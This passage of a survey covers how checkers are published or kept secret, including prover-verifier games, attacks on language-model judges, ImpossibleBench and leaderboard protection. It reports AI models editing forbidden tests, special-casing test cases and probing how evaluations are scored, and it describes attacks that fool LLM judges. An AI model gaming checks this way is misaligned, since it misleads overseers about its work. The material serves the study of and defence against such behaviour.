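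In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which went from several obvious mistakes to a single subtle one. They also note that they used only one fairly easy set of problems, that the method requires known answers for training, and that their attacks on the verifier were far from complete.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows up a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues to separate solving from explaining. One model finds the answer, and a second turns the solution into a form the verifier can check. The explaining model must stay faithful to the solver's answer, so making solutions easier to check should no longer make the answers worse. The sneaky version of the explaining model receives the correct answer so that it can argue for a different one without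 solving the problem.

### When a game produces a sound checker

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) worked out which games lead to a verifier that is sound in the sense of the first section. In their game, the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then chooses the best response, as if it had read the verifier's code. Let *E*<sub>1</sub> be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and *E*<sub>0</sub> its highest on any false one. The verifier tries to minimise *E*<sub>1</sub> + *E*<sub>0</sub>, and the prover tries to minimise *E*<sub>1</sub> − *E*<sub>0</sub>. The prover therefore does best when true claims pass and at least one false claim also passes.

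Hammond and Adam-Day proved that if a problem has any valid proof system, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. Ordinary training minimises average error, but the game has to use the highest errors instead, because a low average can hide a false claim that always passes.

The number of messages also matters. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed an earlier game in 2021, which Kirchner and colleagues adapted, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day constructed a problem that has a valid proof system, but for which an equilibrium of the one-message game may not be a valid system and a valid system may not be an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem links their version to soundness, but it assumes that the prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions.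 Real language models can't implement every such function, and their outputs are partly random.

In one of Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. When the verifier could exchange several messages with the prover, it learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. It could pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. In the one-message game, the verifier couldn't ask anything, and its performance didn't improve.

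The second experiment was closer to practical use. GPT-4o-mini decided whether a program met its description, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The advantage is uncertain because a different training scheme made the lone verifier much more accurate too. That scheme also reduced the share of programs that each protocol's verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, the experiment's closest measure of worst-case error.

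The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and Hammond and Adam-Day didn't include in their experiments some of the methods they had proposed for worst-case errors. They write that the approach should not "be understood as guaranteeing safety". They also warn that it involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the powerful model might learn to manipulate people.

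Later work has been cautious about guarantees. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a question-and-answer procedure between two existing language models, with no further training. It claims no formal soundness or completeness, because the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and the verifier may miss the flaw. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that prover–verifier games in machine learning have mainly been used to train models whose outputs are easier to check.

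### What the defences guarantee

The defences tested on language-model judges lower error rates on particular attacks, but none limits the false-accept rate for every possible prover. The error rates measured on an attack are more informative if the attacker knew about the defence and could adapt to it.

| Defence | What it offers | Test against an attacker who adapts to it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the template secret | The attacker can't see the exact layout | Failed: a search using reworded templates still won 92.1% of comparisons |
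| Training the judge to ignore instructions in answers | Fewer planted instructions succeed | No test of a specific training method, but attackers that adapted over several turns rarely beat the best 2026 models |
| One round of retraining | Few errors on similar forgeries | Tested mainly on a fixed list |
| Repeated retraining in a game | Weaknesses take longer to find | Yes: new attackers trained against each verifier, with better results for larger verifiers |
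| Several judges | Protection from errors that the judges don't share | Partly: attacks on a committee of three still succeeded 39.4% of the time |
| Reference answers | A correct standard, if the judge applies it | A search wasn't necessary, since empty replies passed up to 95.1% of the time |

The first result comes from Zheng and colleagues' experiment with a Llama 3 judge. Their handwritten text also passed a filter that rejects statistically unusual text. The committee figure comes from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), where the strongest attack on a single judge succeeded up to 73.8% of the time.

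Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges count as only about two independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges count as two if *ρ* is about 0.44. This calculation covers ordinary errors, but a forger who knows which judges are on the committee can look for text that misleads most of them. This is feasible for open-weight judges, since attacks designed for one worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time.

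Reference answers work best when an ordinary program compares submissions against them, because instructions planted in a submission don't affect the program. Essays and research papers can't be checked this way because they have no answer key.

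## What to publish and what to withhold about a checker

An answer key works only if the prover hasn't seen it, but the program that compares answers with the key can be public. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs drew a similar line in 1883, when he published six rules for military ciphers, which were used in the field and could be captured. The second rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. The third calls for a key that its users can remember and change whenever they like.

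Under these rules, an army keeps one small, replaceable secret and assumes that the enemy knows everything else, because it can change a leaked key the same day but would have to replace all its equipment if it relied on a secret design that leaked.

Some of the things a checker's owner might hide are easier to replace than others if they leak. The owner can replace a random challenge with almost no effort. A set of exam questions may take weeks to rewrite, and a reward model must be retrained and may still have many of the same weaknesses.

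### Four separate choices

Calling a checker "public" can mean four different things:

- **Code:** people can read the checking procedure, including the weights and instructions of a learned checker.
- **Random choices:** people know which challenges or samples the checker will use.
- **Test items:** people can see the questions, software tests or reference answers.
- **Trials:** people can submit as often as they like and see each verdict.

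An owner can decide each of these separately, but one choice can undo another. Publishing the code usually gives everyone unlimited private trials, because a forger can run a copy. This doesn't work if the checker's verdict depends on something the copy lacks, such as an answer key. But unlimited trials can reveal a hidden answer key, since every score contains some information about it.

Publishing a checker's code lets outsiders find bugs, such as the one behind the false Collatz disproof, which Lean's developers quickly fixed. It also lets others reproduce the checker's verdicts, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. And nobody has to trust the checker's owner, who might make mistakes or favour a friend. Forgers can read the code too, but each repair to an exact checker removes a fault for good, and a correct checker has no faults for them to exploit.

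The case for keeping a checker secret is strongest when no repair can make it sound. If a checker runs 20 tests, a program that stores the 20 expected answers will pass, and adding tests only makes the stored list longer. Retraining a learned checker doesn't remove every error either. Publishing a checker that can't be made sound will therefore always help forgers.

However, a secret may not last if many people have a reason to discover it. Hiding a judge's template did little to stop the attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested. A secret grader can also become a target. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an OpenAI evaluation, found that AI agents had tried to learn how the evaluation was scored.

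### Spot checks

Random choices are the easiest secret to keep, because the checker can draw new ones each time. Suppose an auditor inspects a long record of a computation in which 5% of the entries are false. The probability that 60 random samples miss every false entry is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, so the auditor finds at least one about 95% of the time. Sixty samples work about as well for a million entries as for ten thousand.

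A forger who knows the 60 positions in advance can fill in those entries correctly and falsify all the others, leaving the auditor no chance of finding a fault. The auditor runs the same code as when the forger doesn't know the positions, and only the timing of the random choice differs.

Even with fresh samples, the chance of detection depends heavily on how much of the record is false:

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 60 samples find a fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
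|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 45.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 2,995 |

Spot checks are weak against a forger who needs only a few false entries, so many cryptographic proofs add redundancy to the record.

The number of attempts a forger gets also matters. A record with 5% false entries passes about once in 22 tries, so a forger who can resubmit without penalty will soon succeed, but one who would lose a contract after the first failure has much less reason to try.

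Once the prover has handed over the record, the auditor can publish the sampled positions so that others can repeat the check, just as checkers in public-coin protocols reveal their coins. Others may still suspect the auditor of choosing convenient positions, so the auditor can publish a commitment to the random seed before the record arrives.

### Rules that people can game

Judging people is difficult in a different way, because they can change what the checker measures. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters modelled this in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. The Contestant reads it and changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The Jury wants its decisions to match what each person deserved before making any changes.

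Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose natural score is at least 60. Each extra point costs an applicant $1, and a loan is worth $20 to them. If the lender publishes a threshold of 60, everyone with a natural score of 40 or more will pay to reach it. If the lender publishes a threshold of 80, only people who started at 60 or above will pay to reach it, so the lender gets the group it wanted with a fully public rule. But an honest applicant with a natural score of 65 then has to spend $15 on points that are unrelated to whether they will repay.

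The higher threshold works because every applicant pays the same price per point. If some pay only 50 cents per point, they can afford 40 extra points and reach 80 from a natural score of 40. Raising the threshold to 100 would keep them out but also exclude qualified people who pay the full price, so no threshold on this score separates the two groups.

Finding a good rule can also be computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost. For general costs, they proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This is true even if the Jury knows who deserves to be accepted. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for the less ambitious goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

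A lender could also reveal part of the rule, for example that the threshold is 70, 80 or 90. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that choosing the best set of possibilities to reveal is NP-hard too, if people's initial beliefs about the rule can take any form. These are worst-case results, so a designer may still find a useful rule in a particular case.

People can respond to a public rule without cheating. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) give the example of an exam that leads students to study. They also cite a case from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a social programme. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

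### The cost of disclosure in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured the loss from disclosing a decision rule in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Many lenders there use an app to decide whom to lend to, based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Lenders have a reason to keep their rules secret, but secrecy doesn't always work. One fraudster studied a lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, worked out the rule and took $30,000 in a day.

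Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans. Their app instead paid people for using their phones like someone with a particular trait, such as a high income. The experiment had four parts:

1. In some weeks, people received no reward for changing their behaviour. The app recorded how they normally used their phones, and a survey supplied their true traits.
2. In other weeks, the app offered random rewards for changing one behaviour, such as sending more texts. This showed how easily people could change each one.
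3. The researchers built two rules for each trait. The ordinary rule assumed that people would behave as usual, while the manipulation-resistant rule allowed for how they would respond to the reward.
4. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the rules. Some saw its exact formula and a calculator for their earnings, and the rest learned only which trait the app was trying to detect.

The resistant rule is based on a simple model of behaviour. Suppose a person normally sends *x* texts, the rule pays *β* per text, and sending *m* texts costs the person ½*C*(*m* − *x*)<sup>2</sup> in effort and money. The person does best by sending *x* + *β*/*C* texts. A payment of 3 shillings produces 30 extra texts if *C* is 0.1, but only one if *C* is 3. If *y* is the payment a person should receive, the two rules choose *α* and *β* to minimise different averages:

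- ordinary rule: the average of (*y* − *α* − *βx*)<sup>2</sup>
- resistant rule: the average of (*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*C*))<sup>2</sup>

The resistant rule therefore tends to give less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, especially if some people find it much easier than others. In the experiment, rewards affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. The ordinary rule for income counted both texts sent and texts received. The resistant rule gave much less weight to texts sent and none to texts received.

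The table shows the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the traits.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the resistant rule and disclosing it increased error by only 9.3% compared with the secret ordinary rule, which is the relevant baseline for a lender who now uses one. Compared with a secret resistant rule, the disclosed resistant rule had about 11% more error. The 23% and 9.3% figures have standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the exact increases are uncertain, but the difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant.

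Hiding the formula worked partly because people guessed wrong. When they knew only the trait, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, whereas 75% went in the rewarded direction when they saw the formula. But Björkegren and colleagues never gave anyone a hidden rule for a trait after showing them a formula for it, so the experiment measured the value of hiding a rule that was new to people. Hiding a rule may help less if borrowers have tested and discussed it for years.

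The percentages may also differ for real loans. The behaviours predicted income only weakly, each rule used at most three of them, and the most anyone could earn was about $10 a week. Making a rule understandable takes work too. According to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's online appendix (2026), focus groups struggled with decimals, so the app expressed its formulas in whole shillings, for example 3 shillings for every 10 texts.

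Companies often combine secrecy with regular retraining, so that the rule adapts after people learn to game it. This can fail even with plenty of data. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show the danger, retraining kept switching between two kinds of bad rule and had not settled after 1,000 rounds. Its average squared error was above 1,000 in every round they report, compared with about 7 for the resistant rule.

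### Software tests that a model can read

Programmers often let an AI model see the tests that its code must pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) investigated how often models exploit such tests. They altered tests from two coding benchmarks so that passing them required violating the task description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the description over the tests and to stop if they found a faulty test, so any program that passed was forged evidence.

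One version of the benchmark changed a single expected answer. The other added a test that contradicted an existing one, so no normal program could pass both. On 349 tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. On shorter, self-contained problems it passed only 2.9% of the first version. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that treated the test cases specially.

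Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access on the software projects:

- **Full access:** models could read and change the tests. This was the setting for the rates above.
- **Read-only access:** models could read the tests but not change them. They did as well as before on the original, possible tasks. Cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited the tests, but code written to fit particular tests could still pass.
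- **Hidden tests:** models could not see the tests. Successful cheating fell almost to zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

Hiding the tests made the checker less complete in practice, probably because tests often settle details that the description leaves open. The near-zero cheating rate also doesn't show that hidden tests are sound. A model is unlikely to pass a contradictory test it hasn't seen, but an ordinary wrong program can still pass hidden tests that are too weak. Zhong and colleagues recommend hidden or read-only tests where feasible. A developer could combine the two by showing models some read-only tests and keeping others hidden for the final verdict.

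Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed involved a similar trade-off. It raised the average success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Letting models stop and ask for human help was more useful. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

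### Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

The website Kaggle runs competitions in which participants receive questions and predict the hidden answers, such as which photographs people will like. A public leaderboard shows how well each team did on some of the questions, and a separate set of questions decides the final ranking.

Every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. If the answers are all yes or no, random guesses get about half right, so a set of guesses that scores 51% matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. Someone who combines many such sets can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated this in *The Ladder* with 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard. The combined guesses did much better than chance on those 4,000 but got only about half of the other 8,000 right.

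To prevent this, Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism, which reveals a new score only if it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. Let *R* be the lowest error rate shown so far and *η* a fixed step. For each submission, the Ladder calculates the error rate *e* on the hidden answers:

- If *e* < *R* − *η*, it rounds *e* to the nearest multiple of *η*, shows the result and makes that the new *R*.
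- Otherwise, it shows the old *R* again.

Here is an example with a step of 0.01:

| Submission | Actual error rate | Error rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.22 |

Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, this step limits a participant to seeing about 100 improvements at most, even after a million submissions. Every other reply repeats an earlier number. This leaves relatively few possible sequences of replies, which limits how closely anyone can fit their guesses to the answer key.

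With *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, an attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can have an error of smaller order than (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/2</sup>, so a better method than the Ladder may exist.

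They also tested a version of the Ladder that chooses its own step size, using 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams. Its rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants in that competition had shown little sign of fitting their guesses to the leaderboard, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest. The evidence that it resists attack comes from the simulation and the proof. Honest participants lose some feedback, because the Ladder doesn't show them small improvements.

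A participant with several accounts can get around the limit, since each account receives its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, with *M* accounts and a permitted error of *ε*, the number of hidden answers needed grows roughly as *M*/*ε*<sup>3</sup>, so ten accounts require about ten times as many as one. A competition can publish the Ladder's code in full, but it has to keep the answers secret and control who opens accounts.

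### Watermarks that anyone can check

A watermark is a pattern that a language model puts into its text so that a checker can later recognise the text as the model's. Many schemes use the same secret key to add the pattern and to detect it. If a company published such a checker with its key, anyone could put the watermark on text that the company's model never wrote. The company therefore has to run every check itself, and everyone else has to trust its verdicts.

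Digital signatures avoid this problem by using two keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hid a signature of this kind in the text itself. In outline, the scheme works like this:

1. The model writes a first block of text normally.
2. The company signs that block with its private key. The signature is a string of 0s and 1s.
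3. The model writes another block for each digit of the signature. A public function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible block, and the model redraws each block until it gets the right digit.
4. A checker reads the digits back from the text and uses the public key to confirm that they are a valid signature of the first block.

Redrawing takes about two tries per block on average and does not noticeably change how the model writes. The only secret is the private key, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. The checker doesn't contain that key, so a forger who reads the checker's code still can't sign a new block. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that knowing the public key doesn't weaken the scheme's guarantees.

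The scheme needs a lot of text. With a 300-digit signature and 16-token blocks, the first block and the signature take 301 × 16 = 4,816 tokens, which is several thousand words. The model must also have a real choice of wording in each block, so predictable text is a problem. Fairoze and colleagues use error correction to handle such passages. Someone who rewrites enough of the text can still remove the watermark, so its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

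A better watermark would survive heavy editing and still be impossible to forge. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that researchers have shown such public watermarks are possible in principle but not yet practical. Another approach trains one neural network to add the watermark and a separate one to detect it, so the company can publish the detector. This method has no cryptographic guarantee, so the case for publishing the detector is weaker than it is for a signature.

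### Choices for each kind of checker

What an owner should publish depends mainly on whether repairs can make the checker sound and how easily the owner can replace anything kept secret.

| Checker | Safe to publish | Must stay fresh or secret | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate checkers, proof-carrying code and proof assistants | All code, definitions and proofs | Nothing | Hiding the code would leave bugs unfound and force users to trust the owner |
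| Interactive proofs | The code, and each challenge after the prover has committed | Challenges until then, and private coins throughout | The proof convinces only those who trust that the challenges were fresh |
| Proofs with hashed challenges | The code and the hash function | Nothing, but the hash must cover everything the prover chooses | Hiding the code would stop others from checking proofs |
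| Proofs with a secret setup | The code and the final parameters | The setup secret, which participants must destroy | Users must trust that at least one participant destroyed their share |
| Robustness verifiers for neural networks | The code and the limits on rounding error | Nothing, if the verifier allows for rounding | Hiding the code would leave arithmetic faults unfound |
| Checks of training transcripts | The code and the tolerance, though no scheme is proven sound | The checkpoints to be re-run, until the trainer submits the transcript | Outsiders must trust that the choice was random |
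| Audits of explanations and decisions | The audit method | The auditor's queries and reference data, until the audit ends | The company can't check the data before the verdict |
| Rules for judging people | The rule, if it allows for manipulation | Weights on features that are easy to fake, if it doesn't | People can't tell why the rule rejected them |
| Reward models | The training method and measured error rates | The model, and a separate test of true quality | Outsiders can't look for errors |
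| Language-model judges | General criteria and results against adaptive attacks | Some test cases, with a limit on trials | Authors can't reproduce or easily challenge a verdict |
| Software tests | The specification and some of the tests | The tests that decide the final verdict | Honest programmers lose useful information |
| Leaderboards | The scoring code and the questions | The answers, and most of the feedback on repeated submissions | Small improvements don't show |
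| Publicly detectable watermarks | The detector and the public key | The private signing key | The company must guard the key, but anyone can still check |
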